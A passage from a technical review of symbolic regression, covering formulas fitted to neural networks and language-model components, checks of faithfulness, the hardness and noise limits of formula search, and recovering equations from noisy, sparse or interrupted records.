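| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |

Replacing layers with formulas avoids between a fifth and a third of the performance loss caused by leaving the layers out. Most of the remaining loss comes from the compression, since keeping the original layer with the same compression is no better. The method failed on some layers. Replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 107, and replacing the second raised it by 1,982. Even where the replacement works, the formulas are short but tell a reader little, because their variables are blends of 1,536 internal numbers that have no names.

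They also fitted formulas to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B, another small model, on arithmetic questions. For the product of two three-digit numbers, PySR chose

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms in such formulas as systematic errors by the model. This one looks more like a correction for a few inputs. With the constants as printed, the fraction is smaller than 4 for every three-digit number except 132, 223, 842 and 933, where it is in the hundreds or more. The plain product $x_0x_1$ was also on the Pareto front and is probably the better description.

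Attention heads depend on which words are in a sentence, so numerical formulas describe them poorly. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead had a language model write short Python programs that take a sentence and predict how strongly a head links each word to the others. They scored the overlap between predicted and real links, where 100% is a perfect match. The best program for each head was almost always written for a different head. These best programs averaged 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with three billion weights.

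*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, 2026) examines the vectors, or lists of numbers, in which networks hold information. When an equation that builds these vectors from a symbolic structure replaced the network's own way of producing them, the network's behaviour stayed largely the same. This held for small networks that manipulate lists and for large language models on arithmetic, logic, code and language. The equations describe how a network encodes a structure such as a list, but they don't provide a short formula for what the network does with it.

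### Whether the formula describes the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation faithful only if its stages match the stages of the network's computation. Matching the outputs is not enough, because different computations can have the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues produced a clear example with a simulated spring. Their network normally computed

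$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t,$$

but when they blocked its access to the last two outputs, it learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}.$$

The two rules are algebraically equivalent, so a formula fitted only to the outputs could not reveal which one a given network uses.

A formula's faithfulness to its network is also separate from its accuracy about the world. The dark-matter formula was more accurate than its network in dense regions, so it can't accurately describe what the network computes there. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), by contrast, a linear formula matched a network's predictions of medical costs closely, with a score of 0.92, but predicted the actual costs less well than the network did.

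The most common check is to put the formula back into the network and see whether the network still works. The result means little without a comparison, since many parts of a large network are nearly dispensable. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the attention heads in each model with programs, and perplexity rose by 16% in the best case. Using programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% after only 5 to 10% of the heads were replaced. But in TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them. For those heads, a good overlap score is therefore weak evidence that the program explains something the model relies on.

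Retraining after the substitution weakens the check further, because the rest of the network can adapt to a wrong formula. SymTorch supports retraining, which is useful for building a fast hybrid model, but good performance afterwards is only weak evidence about the original network.

A stronger check is to change a value inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes as the equation predicts. McCoy did this with language models and could alter their behaviour in targeted ways. Because the search is random, it also helps to repeat it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes 50 separate searches on the predictions of one small network, to see which formulas kept appearing. A formula that recurs is a stable summary of the network's outputs, but it may not describe how the network computes them.

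### Limits of scale

The successes all involve functions with very few inputs. A KAN curve has one, a piece of Zhang's transformer has two, and Cranmer's message formulas could use about seven. Tan's formulas for Qwen had 32, and most of the accuracy loss came from the compression, before any formula was fitted. Even eight inputs can be too many. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to networks trained on two tables with eight columns, one on house prices and one on the strength of concrete. Each formula only had to match the network near one chosen case, but in four of the ten cases it did worse than a constant.

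Local formulas did better at reproducing the network's yes-or-no decisions and classifications. On six tables with 4 to 108 columns, they agreed with the network on at least 95% of nearby cases in 28 of 30 tests, and on 32% and 5% in the other two. But each formula holds only around a single case, so a user would need a new formula for the next case.

Networks that process language or images are much further from being reduced to formulas. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no single pixel means anything by itself. Compressing the picture helps only if the few remaining numbers correspond to something simple. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary transformers store many features in overlapping directions, which makes it hard to isolate a variable for a formula. Tan and colleagues add that a network without a suitable structure may spread one function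 over several parts.

There may also be no short formula to find. A language model that can name the capital of every country has to store nearly two hundred unrelated pairs, and no formula much shorter than the list will produce them. The law of gravity fits on one line because the same rule applies to every pair of bodies, but much of what a language model learns follows no such general rule.

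## What can be determined when every variable is measured

Even when a short formula exists and the data include every variable in it, a search can fail to find it because there are too many formulas to try or the measurements are too noisy. The search can also fail because two formulas agree in every state the system visits, in which case neither a faster computer nor a longer record of the same motion will help.

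### How hard the search is

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that finding the best-fitting formula is at least as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that solves every case of a problem this hard, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof uses the puzzle of whether a given total can be reached by adding numbers from a list, each usable any number of times. With 6, 10 and 15, you can reach 31 by using each number once, but you can't reach 29. The puzzle becomes a regression problem with a single data point, $x_1 = 6$, $x_2 = 10$, $x_3 = 15$ and $y = 31$, and addition as the only allowed operation. The formula $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ fits exactly, while for $y = 29$ no formula does. A program that always found the best formula would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and the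 general puzzle was already known to be NP-hard. Allowing a free constant doesn't make the problem easier, because a second data point with zeros in every column forces the constant to be zero.

This result concerns the worst case, where the puzzles have many numbers with many digits. When the numbers are small, a computer can solve them by working upwards from 1 and marking each total it can reach. Scientists also don't usually fit dozens of columns to one data point. Virgolin and Pissis considered only the fit to the given data, with no penalty on formula length, so the theorem doesn't address whether the best-fitting formula is the true one. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) objects that their proof covers only sums and offers another, based on a network-design problem, which is also a worst-case result.

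For a given search, the length of the formula matters more. The longest formula in the AI Feynman benchmark has 40 nodes, and *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) estimates that there are about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ ways to fill in a tree of that shape. Testing a billion per second would take about four million billion years. Exhaustive search is practical for short formulas. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, applied it to three open problems in astrophysics, including the expansion history of the universe, and in each found many functions that beat the standard ones.

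Structure can also shrink the search. *Vertical Symbolic Regression* (2023) proves that, for one class of formulas, adding variables gradually while holding the others constant replaces an exponentially large search with a modest number of small ones. A hard search doesn't necessarily need a lot of data, though *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that people often conflate how hard a search is with how much data it needs.

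### When noise hides the formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked when the true formula is identifiable at all, however good the search. They gave each formula $m$ a description length, which is roughly the length of the shortest message that states the formula and then the data with its help:

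$$\mathcal{H}(m) = \frac{N}{2}\ln(2\pi e\, s^2) + \frac{k+1}{2}\ln N - \ln p(m).$$

Here $N$ is the number of data points, $s$ the formula's root mean squared error, $k$ its number of constants, and $p(m)$ its probability before anyone sees the data. $p(m)$ is based on how often each operation appears in a collection of known equations. The formula with the shortest description is the most probable one given the data, so no method with the same information can choose better.

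The rival to worry about is the formula $y = \theta$, which has no operations and is therefore the most plausible beforehand. It misses all the variation in the true formula's output. When the noise is small, that costs it dearly. When the noise is large, the missed variation adds little to an error that is already big, while the true formula still costs just as much to state. The two descriptions become equally long at a noise level of about

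$$s^\times \approx \sqrt{\frac{N\,\delta^2}{2\Delta + (k-1)\ln N}},$$

where $\delta^2$ is the variance of the true formula's output and $\Delta = \ln\big(p(\text{constant})/p(\text{true})\big)$. Beyond this level, the data favour the constant.

For example, suppose astronomers measure the period of each of Kepler's six planets a hundred times, with random errors. The six periods have a standard deviation of 10.6 years, and Kepler's form has one constant. If Kepler's form is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less plausible beforehand than $T = \theta$, the limit on the standard deviation of the errors is $10.6\sqrt{600/20}$, or about 58 years. The limit is this high because averaging a hundred measurements of each period cuts the error to 5.8 years.

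The real limit is lower, because some wrong formulas come closer to the true periods than a constant does. The formula $T = \theta a$ misses them by only 2.1 years. If it is $e^4$ times more plausible than Kepler's form before the data are considered, it is preferred once the noise exceeds about 18 years. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues therefore call their formula for the limit an upper bound.

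In Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's simulations, the estimated noise limit for recovering the true formula was close to the actual limit. At each noise level, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points from a known formula. At low noise, the true formula always had the shortest description. From a noise level of about 0.6, some datasets favoured another formula, and above 2 virtually all did. Near the limit, predictions on new data were noticeably worse than the best possible, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that several formulas then describe the same data in conflicting ways. Far above the limit, nearly all the remaining error was noise, so even a wrong formula could predict as well as possible.

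The claim that no method can do better applies to methods that have only the data and the same starting probabilities. A chemist with good reason to expect a certain form has a smaller $\Delta$ and so a higher noise limit. More data also raises the limit, roughly as the square root of $N$, so enough data can overcome any finite noise if the data include places where the formulas differ.

### Two laws for one orbit

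Sometimes they don't, as with gravity and the spring on a circular orbit. At position $\mathbf{r}$, a distance $r$ from the sun, the two laws give a planet these accelerations:

$$f_{\text{gravity}} = -\frac{\Gamma}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad f_{\text{spring}} = -\frac{\Gamma}{R^3}\,\mathbf{r},$$

with $\Gamma = GM$ and $R$ the distance at which the two pulls match. On a circular orbit of radius $R$, $r = R$ at every moment and the two expressions are identical. Even perfect measurements over a million years would fit both.

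Real orbits are not quite circular. The ratio of the spring's pull to gravity's is $(r/R)^3$, and the Earth's distance from the sun varies by about 1.7% either side of its average, so the two pulls differ by up to 5%. For Mercury, whose distance varies by 21%, they differ by up to 75%. Gallo and colleagues show that the evidence per measurement grows roughly with the square of the variation in distance, so an orbit half as eccentric needs about four times as many measurements to give the same evidence.

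Another case is the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. One of its solutions is a single hump that travels at constant speed $c$ without changing shape. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) points out that the same hump satisfies the much simpler equation $u_t = -c\,u_x$, where $u$ is the height of the water and the subscripts mark its rates of change in time and along the channel. Data with two humps of different heights would distinguish the two equations, because under Korteweg–De Vries the taller hump travels faster.

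Even with linear equations, more than one system can fit the same data. If two quantities $x$ and $y$ decay at the same rate and $y$ starts at twice $x$, then $y$ stays at twice $x$, and nobody can tell from the data whether $x$ falls in proportion to itself or to $y$. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a result that linear systems with few terms have a nonzero chance of producing the same data as a different system.

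### The moment matrix

Gallo and colleagues use one object to measure how well a record separates the candidates. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_p$ be the candidate terms, and let each equation be a weighted sum of them. The moment matrix $M$ holds the average product of each pair of terms over the states that the system visits:

$$M_{ij} = \text{average of } \phi_i\phi_j.$$

If two equations have weights $\xi$ and $\tilde\xi$, the average squared difference between the rates they give is

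$$D = (\xi - \tilde\xi)^\top M\, (\xi - \tilde\xi).$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is the smallest value $D$ can take when the squared differences in the weights add up to 1.

For the orbit, take $R = 1$ and $\Gamma = 1$, and let the candidates for acceleration in the $x$ direction be $x$ and $x/r^3$. On the circle they are equal, and the average of $x^2$ is one half, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

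Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives $D = 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. This change replaces gravity with the spring. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero. Another thousand orbits would not change it, because all four averages would stay the same, and more data only improves the estimate of $M$.

Different data can change $M$ itself. Adding an equal number of points from a second planet at distance 2 raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0.14. Gallo and colleagues simulated a system that settles onto a circle. With 600 points from the circle, the equations were not unique. When they replaced half of those points with points from before the system settled, both SINDy and PySR recovered the equations exactly.

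If the smallest eigenvalue is small but not zero, the candidates differ, and the number of measurements needed to separate them grows as $\sigma^2/D$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the rates. More data and less noise can then help. Shortening the list of candidates can also help, even when the smallest eigenvalue is zero, if it removes an incorrect candidate that causes the ambiguity.

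A researcher can compute the eigenvalue before searching, without knowing the true equation. But Gallo and colleagues haven't tested whether it predicts success on its own, and they warn that noise in the measured states can make a zero eigenvalue look positive. The regression then returns a single answer that depends on the noise. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) derives thresholds for judging uniqueness from noisy data.

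### One atmosphere, three kinds of behaviour

Earlier studies of how behaviour affects recovery compared different systems, so a difference in results could have come from the equations themselves. Gallo and colleagues instead varied the behaviour of one system at a time, mainly that of Lorenz-84:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_0 &= -x_1^2 - x_2^2 - 0.25x_0 + 0.25F,\\
\dot{x}_1 &= x_0x_1 - 4x_0x_2 - x_1 + 1,\\
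\dot{x}_2 &= 4x_0x_1 + x_0x_2 - x_2.
\end{aligned}$$

They changed only the forcing $F$, which represents the heating that drives the winds. Depending on $F$, the model settles to a steady state, repeats a small or large cycle, or becomes chaotic, meaning it never repeats and tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. They studied one steady regime, two periodic ones and five chaotic ones, recording all three variables after the model had settled into its long-term behavior.

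SINDy had a library of the 20 terms up to degree three, and PySR could add, subtract and multiply. The score, Soft F1, is 1 for an exact equation and gives partial credit for a right term with a wrong constant. Leaving the constant 1 out of the second equation, for example, scores 0.865, and changing its 4 to a 2 scores 0.842. These are the results with noiseless data:

| Behaviour | Smallest eigenvalue | SINDy | PySR | SINDy, true terms only | PySR, true terms only |
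|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.25 at most | 0.25 at most | 0 | 0.49 |
| Small cycle | 0.00006 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Large cycle | 0.0016 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Chaotic | 0.0017 to 0.0050 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |

The large cycle and the chaotic regimes reached 0.99 by about 2,100 points. The steady state stayed at or below 0.25 from 20 points to 10,000, and restricting the list to the true terms did not fix this, because many different equations fit a steady state equally well. At the balance point of 20 hares and 10 lynxes, $x - 0.1xy$ is zero, but so are $3x - 0.3xy$, $x - 2y$ and an expression with no terms.

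SINDy scored 0.64 on the small cycle with its standard settings. With settings tuned using the true constants, it scored 1.0 from only about 30 noiseless points, but its score fell to 0.60 with 2% noise and 0.28 with 5%.

Noise lowered the scores in every regime, and its effect depended on the program and on how the program estimated the rates. With 10% noise, SINDy scored 0.55 and 0.44 on two chaotic regimes and 0.30 on the large cycle. With 20% noise, PySR scored 0.25 on the most chaotic regime and about 0.47 on the large cycle.

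The perfect $R^2$ mentioned at the start, from a library without any true term, came from the small cycle. Because that library held only eight cubic terms, all of them wrong, neither program scored above 0.16 in any regime. The held-out points came from later on the same trajectory, so they lay on the same small loop, where a combination of cubic terms can closely approximate the true rates. A test on states away from the loop would have been much harder to pass.

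### Does discovery require chaos?

In *When is a System Discoverable from Data? Discovery Requires Chaos*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) proved that a single trajectory can determine its equation among all continuous functions, not just those on a list, only if it comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region. If the trajectory avoids some patch, you can change the equation inside that patch without affecting the record.

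Analytic functions, which include polynomials, sines and exponentials, are less flexible, because changing one in a patch changes it elsewhere. If the equation is analytic, a trajectory can determine it without going everywhere. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that for a chaotic system with three variables, it is enough for the trajectory to trace out a set of dimension above 2. Chaotic trajectories of Lorenz's three-variable model of convection trace out a set of dimension about 2.06, so they can determine its equations.

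A conserved quantity rules this out. With the constants used earlier for the hares and lynxes, the quantity

$$G = x^3y^2e^{-0.15x-0.2y}$$

keeps the same value $c$ all the way round a cycle. So the equation

$$\dot{x} = x - 0.1xy + (G - c)$$

fits a record of that cycle perfectly, and so does any other multiple of $G - c$. Adding a second cycle, with the value $c_2$, doesn't settle the matter, because $(G - c)(G - c_2)$ is zero on both. No finite number of cycles can single out the true equation among all analytic functions, even if someone counts every animal.

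Yet sparse regression found the hares' equation from nine valleys, because its library had six terms and $G$ was not among them. The two papers are mostly compatible for the same reason. Both ask whether two different candidate equations can agree at every visited state, but Shumaylov and colleagues allow every continuous or analytic function, while Gallo and colleagues allow only a short list. Shumaylov and colleagues accept that non-chaotic systems can be recovered with a restricted search, many more trajectories or a known conservation law. They also give an example of a non-chaotic trajectory that spirals in to a point and still determines its equation among analytic functions. Gallo and colleagues accept that chaos may be necessary for a general class of equations.

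The experiments agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Shumaylov and colleagues fitted cubic polynomials to Lorenz-96, another atmospheric model, with 40 variables, and found that the fit predicted rates of change at unfamiliar states only once the forcing was high enough for chaos. Gallo and colleagues object that this measures prediction instead of recovery. The objection is weaker here because many of the test states lay well away from the trajectory, where a wrong polynomial would probably fail. In Gallo and colleagues' five-variable version of Lorenz-96, both cycles had a smallest eigenvalue of zero, and SINDy scored about 0.10 on the large cycle with an amount of data that gave nearly 1.0 under chaos. But in Lorenz-84, SINDy did as well on the large cycle as under chaos. Chaos often helps because it takes a system to many states, but it isn't required when the list of candidates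 is short.

Chaotic motion isn't always sufficient either. A frictionless double pendulum is chaotic in the everyday sense, but it conserves energy, so the argument about $G$ also applies to it.

Symbolic regression in practice is closer to the setting of Gallo and colleagues, since the user always limits the operations and the size of the equation. The result then depends partly on those limits and not only on the data. With a record of one cycle, a search selects $x - 0.1xy$ over the version with $G - c$ only because it is shorter. This choice is sensible, but the record contains no evidence for it. A second cycle from a different starting point would provide some, because $G$ has a different value there and the version with $G - c$ would not fit unless it were made longer still.

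## Experiments with noisy, sparse or interrupted records

Even when a record covers enough states, a search can find the wrong equation if the readings are noisy or far apart. In the experiments below, the researchers had readings of every variable, but only at certain moments and usually with some error. Most of the difficulty comes from the rates of change, which many programs try to match but observers rarely measure.

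### How small errors become large ones

The simplest estimate of a rate is the centred difference. It subtracts the reading before a given moment from the reading after it and divides by the time between them:

$$\dot{x}(t) \approx \frac{x(t+\Delta) - x(t-\Delta)}{2\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between successive readings. If each reading has a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the rate has an error of about $\sigma/(\sqrt{2}\,\Delta)$. With readings good to 0.01 every 0.1 time units, that is 0.07. Taking readings ten times as often raises it to 0.7, because the formula now divides the same errors by a tenth of the time.

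Readings that are far apart cause the opposite problem, because the curve bends between them. These are the two errors for $x = \sin t$ where it is steepest and the true rate is 1:

| Time between readings | Error from the readings | Error from the spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.16 |

A regression over many rates averages out part of the random error, but not the error from the spacing between readings, which makes the rate too small at every point of the wave. With readings half a cycle apart, the formula compares points a whole cycle apart, so every estimated rate is zero.

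### Smoothing, integrating and simulating

Savitzky–Golay smoothing fits a low-degree polynomial to a window of neighbouring readings and uses its slope in the middle as the rate. With 21 readings spaced 0.1 apart, the random error in the rate falls from 0.07 to 0.004. But the window is two time units wide, and the steepest rate of the sine wave comes out a tenth too small. Gallo and colleagues tried this smoothing with SINDy and PySR, and both programs tolerated more noise but still failed when the noise was high enough. Smoothed rates also look more reliable than they are, because two neighbouring rates share 20 of their 21 readings and so have nearly the same error. A program that treats them as independent may add terms just to fit that error.

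Another approach is to integrate the equation instead of differentiating the data. For the hares,

$$x(t_2) - x(t_1) = \alpha\int_{t_1}^{t_2} x\,dt - \beta\int_{t_1}^{t_2} xy\,dt.$$

The program estimates both integrals by summing the readings between the two dates, then finds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by regression as before. Over one time unit, the left side has an error of 0.014 however often the readings come, and extra readings only make the integrals more accurate. The weak form multiplies the equation by a smooth function $w(t)$ that is zero at both ends of the window. Integration by parts then gives

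$$\int w\,\dot{x}\,dt = -\int \dot{w}\,x\,dt,$$

so the only thing to differentiate is $w$, which the user chose and knows exactly. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) recommends weak and integral forms for noisy, sparsely sampled data. They still need enough readings to estimate the integrals, though, and a long gap has none.

A program can also simulate each candidate equation. It picks trial constants and starting values, steps the equation forward in small increments, compares the result with the data, and adjusts the constants. Irregular readings aren't a problem because the program compares the two only at the moments that have readings. The method takes a lot of computing time, since every candidate needs many simulations and the equations for all the variables have to be simulated together. Long simulations also work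 poorly for chaotic systems, where a slight error in the starting values soon makes the simulation diverge from the data.

Simulating only from each reading to the next avoids much of this. Suppose the true equation is $\dot{x} = x$ and readings come every 0.5 time units. A program that takes a single step between readings will fit a growth constant of 1.30 instead of 1, but five smaller steps bring the estimate down to 1.05. In *Symbolic Discovery of Stochastic Differential Equations with Genetic Programming*, de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2026) searched for predator-prey equations with a random component, and recovered them better from sparse samples with five steps than with one.

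### A test of integration against estimated rates

In *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025) added whole simulated trajectories to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's description-length method. Their program computes each candidate equation's description length from the raw readings, so it can evaluate the equation without using rates of change.

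The tests used data on growth that levels off, $\dot{x} = x - x^2$, with 120 readings, and on predators and prey, with 180. Each condition had 40 datasets with different random errors. In the first test, each candidate equation was a sum of up to four items from a short list of polynomial terms, which gave 30 possible equations for the growth data and 162 for each animal. The program tried all of them and chose the one with the shortest description.

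The integral version recovered the true equation at higher noise and from fewer readings than any other method. The same program with centred differences was the most noise-sensitive of the Bayesian versions. With smoothed rates it did much better, but it sometimes failed when noise was low or data were plentiful, because it overfitted rates that looked more precise than they were. Since the three versions tried the same candidates, the differences between them come from how they handled the rates.

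The comparison with sparse regression is harder to interpret because weak SINDy, run on many resampled copies of the data, also avoids estimating rates of change. Its equations were fairly close to the true ones, but it rarely identified them exactly when the library included terms beyond quadratic. The Bayesian program's advantage may come partly from trying every combination of terms.

In a second test, the programs could build any formula from arithmetic, powers and exponentials. With the integral method, the true equation again remained the most plausible candidate up to much higher noise. Beyond that limit, the method returned wrong equations whose predictions differed from the readings by only about the measurement error, the best any equation can do. Both systems were simple and had evenly spaced readings, so these tests give little evidence about long gaps.

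### Filling the gaps with a learned model

Another approach is to fill in the record before searching for an equation. A neural differential equation is a neural network that takes the current state and outputs its rate of change. A numerical routine uses these rates to step the state forward, and training adjusts the weights until the resulting curve passes close to the readings. The trained model then gives the state and its rate of change at any moment. *A Data-Driven Method for Modeling Creep-Fatigue Stress-Strain Behavior Using Neural ODEs* (2025) describes this procedure for metal under load, with SINDy finding the equation in the final step. *Robust Moment Identification for Nonlinear PDEs via a Neural ODE Approach* (2025) instead deletes small coefficients during training, and reports success with records so sparse that SINDy fails entirely.

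Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, ran PySR on a neural network's output. The system models bacteria adjusting to a change in nutrients, with three equations for the quantities $\psi$, $\phi$ and $\chi$. They trained the network on 10% of the simulated data, using ten readings an hour from the first two hours of 12 runs. PySR recovered two of the three equations from the network's output, whether or not the training data had 5% noise. It recovered only one when run directly on noisy simulation data.

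PySR got the equation for $\psi$ wrong in three of four attempts. The researchers gave PySR an extra column for $\lambda$, a quantity in that equation that depends on $\psi$ and $\phi$.

| Source of the data | Formula for $\dot{\psi}$ |
|---|---|
| True equation | $2.079 - 3.78\phi - \lambda - \lambda\psi$ |
| Simulation, no noise | $2.076 - 3.77\phi - \lambda - \lambda\psi$ |
| Simulation, 5% noise | $1.410 - \lambda$ |
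| Network trained without noise | $2.024 - 3.54\phi - \lambda - \psi$ |
| Network trained with 5% noise | $2.006 - 3.67\phi - \lambda$ |

The average of $\lambda$ in the run was 1.410, so the formula from the noisy simulation depends only on how far $\lambda$ is from its average. The last formula is much closer to the true equation but lacks the term $\lambda\psi$. That term averages only 0.045, and the formula's lower constant makes up for the omission. Its mean squared error is 0.0002, and a reader without the true equation would have no reason to suspect a missing term.

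Ioannou and colleagues suggest that the network filters out noise, which is plausible. However, the network learned from 12 runs and the direct search used one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra runs.

The network can also replace only the unknown part of an equation. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) treated the births of prey and deaths of predators as known and used a network to learn the rest. Bayesian symbolic regression then produced ten candidate formulas for the missing part. Many contained the product of the two populations, but most often the formula was slightly too simple and had no constants.

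Any filler has to assume something about how the system moves between readings. Thanasutives and Kawahara (2026), in *Dynamics-aware identification of governing equations from sparse and noisy data*, show how much this matters. They simulated two systems, kept only every 8th to every 64th reading, and added up to 10% noise. Their filler computes a list of functions of the state at each reading, finds the matrix that best turns each list into the next, and takes the fifth root of that matrix to advance a fifth of the way. SINDy then works on the denser record. The table gives the median error in the constants, relative to their overall size:

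| System | No filling | Polynomial functions | Distance-based functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz's convection model | 0.911 | 0.526 | 0.932 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.107 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Both true equations consist of polynomials, which gives the polynomial filler an advantage that a user with an unknown system couldn't count on. For Lorenz's model, using the other filler was slightly worse than using none, and even with the better one, the constants were far from their true values. The researchers used the true equations to choose SINDy's threshold, so all these errors are best cases.

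A separate test used a population that grows and spreads along a line, and the number of terms was chosen without using the true equation. Without filling, SINDy found the wrong terms in all five trials, and in three of them it replaced the term for spreading with a constant. With filling, it found the right terms every time.

### Removing stretches of a record

Zhang, Liu and Sun (2024), in *Vision-based Discovery of Nonlinear Dynamics for 3D Moving Target*, tested interrupted records by simulating videos of a moving object from three cameras and blocking the view for parts of the time. Their program fits a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, together with a sparse equation. It penalises the spline for straying from the readings and for having slopes that disagree with the equation at many random moments, including some inside the gaps, so the equation guides the curve there.

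For comparison, they also fitted the spline first and then ran SINDy on it. The table gives the error in the constants for a chaotic three-variable system:

| Missing stretches | Spline and equation together | Spline first, then SINDy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gaps of 1% of the record | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 20 gaps of 1% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| 5 gaps of 2% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| 5 gaps of 4% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The joint fit found exactly the right terms in all four cases. The two-step method missed at least one true term and added at least one false one every time, even with only a tenth of the record missing. With gaps of 1% of the record each, the joint fit worked until about half the record was missing. With five longer gaps, it worked up to a total of about 20%, or 4% per gap. *Physics-informed Spline Learning for Nonlinear Dynamics Discovery* (2021), which introduced this kind of joint fit, notes that it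 fails if the library is wrong and doesn't apply when a variable is missing from the whole record.

The total amount of missing data is by itself a poor guide to whether equations can be recovered. Tran and Ward (2016), in *Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data*, recovered Lorenz's equations with 72% of 5,000 readings corrupted. Their program, which was not told which readings were bad, looks for the equations that leave the fewest moments unexplained, and it estimated every constant to within 0.05%. But each bad stretch lasted at most 50 readings, or 0.025 time units, while the system takes about 0.75 to complete a loop. The good readings were also exact. At their spacing of 0.0005, errors of 0.01 would have put each estimated rate of change off by about 14. Recovery became less reliable when the whole record lasted two time units or less, even with equally dense readings.

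Recovery can also fail because the record is too short, even when the rates of change are accurate. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) calculated the rates from a dense simulation, then discarded most of the readings. Recovery still failed when the record covered less than 1.7% of the reference time span and contained fewer than ten time points.

Dropping readings at random is a milder test than removing continuous stretches. If half of 200 readings disappear at random, the longest gap is usually about seven readings. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested ODEFormer by dropping readings at random and found that it handled the missing readings well but was more affected by noise.

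### Gaps in conditions

When a record has gaps in time, the missing states may appear again later. If a survey misses one winter and the hares and lynxes repeat their cycle, next winter's counts cover the same conditions. A record with no missing dates can still leave out some conditions. If the number of hares never exceeds 10, the straight line $0.093x$ matches the earlier formula for the hares that one lynx kills in a month, $0.1x/(1 + 0.01x)$, to within 0.03 kills. At 300 hares, the line gives 28 kills, but the true answer is 7.5.

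Ioannou and colleagues ran into the same problem. Without the extra column for $\lambda$, PySR recovered only one of the three equations, even from noiseless data. The formula for $\lambda$ contains the fraction $\psi/(\psi + k)$, but $\psi$ was on average eight times as large as $k$, so the fraction stayed close to 1 and the data contained little evidence of it. Readings with $\psi$ close to $k$ would have helped, but more frequent measurements would not.

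A gap-filling model can't supply those readings. Points it adds along a path the system has already covered leave the moment matrix almost unchanged, and points it adds elsewhere reflect its own assumptions. In another experiment, Ioannou and colleagues trained a network on a pole balanced on a cart, starting from a limited range of angles and speeds. The network often predicted well from starting points outside that range, but mainly when they lay on the same paths as the training data. An equation fitted to its output away from those paths would describe the network's extrapolations, which may be wrong.

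Testing an equation from a new starting point can reveal this kind of failure. When d'Ascoli and colleagues did so, the share of accurate predictions fell by about half for every method they compared. Collecting data from several starting points helps prevent such failures. Wu and Xiu (2018), in *Numerical Aspects for Approximating Governing Equations Using Data*, recommend taking many short bursts of readings instead of following one long trajectory. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that spreading the same 100 readings over more starting points improved recovery for every method tested.

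## What theory says about variables that are never measured

More starting points and denser readings can't make up for a variable that is missing from the whole record. The simplest case is a hidden constant, such as the mass of a star. With distances in units of the Earth's distance, periods in years and $M$ in units of the sun's mass, Newton's version of Kepler's law becomes

$$T = \frac{a^{3/2}}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

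A planet at $a = 1$ takes 1.41 years to orbit a star of half the sun's mass, 1 year to orbit the sun, and 0.71 years to orbit a star twice the sun's mass, so no formula in $a$ alone can fit all three periods.

If a table mixes planets of the three stars evenly at every distance and leaves out the stars' masses, the formula with the smallest squared error is $T = 1.04\,a^{3/2}$, because 1.04 is the average of the three periods at $a = 1$. This formula has the right form, but its periods are 26% too short for planets of the light star and 47% too long for planets of the heavy one. Adding more planets from the same stars would not reduce these errors.

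A column with the stars' names would fix this. A search could then fit a separate constant for each star and would find 1.41, 1 and 0.71, which give the masses relative to the sun's. It could not find the masses in kilograms, because the full law contains only the product $GM$. If $G$ were half as large and every star twice as heavy, all the orbits would be the same, so physicists had to measure $G$ in the laboratory.

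### Eliminating the lynxes

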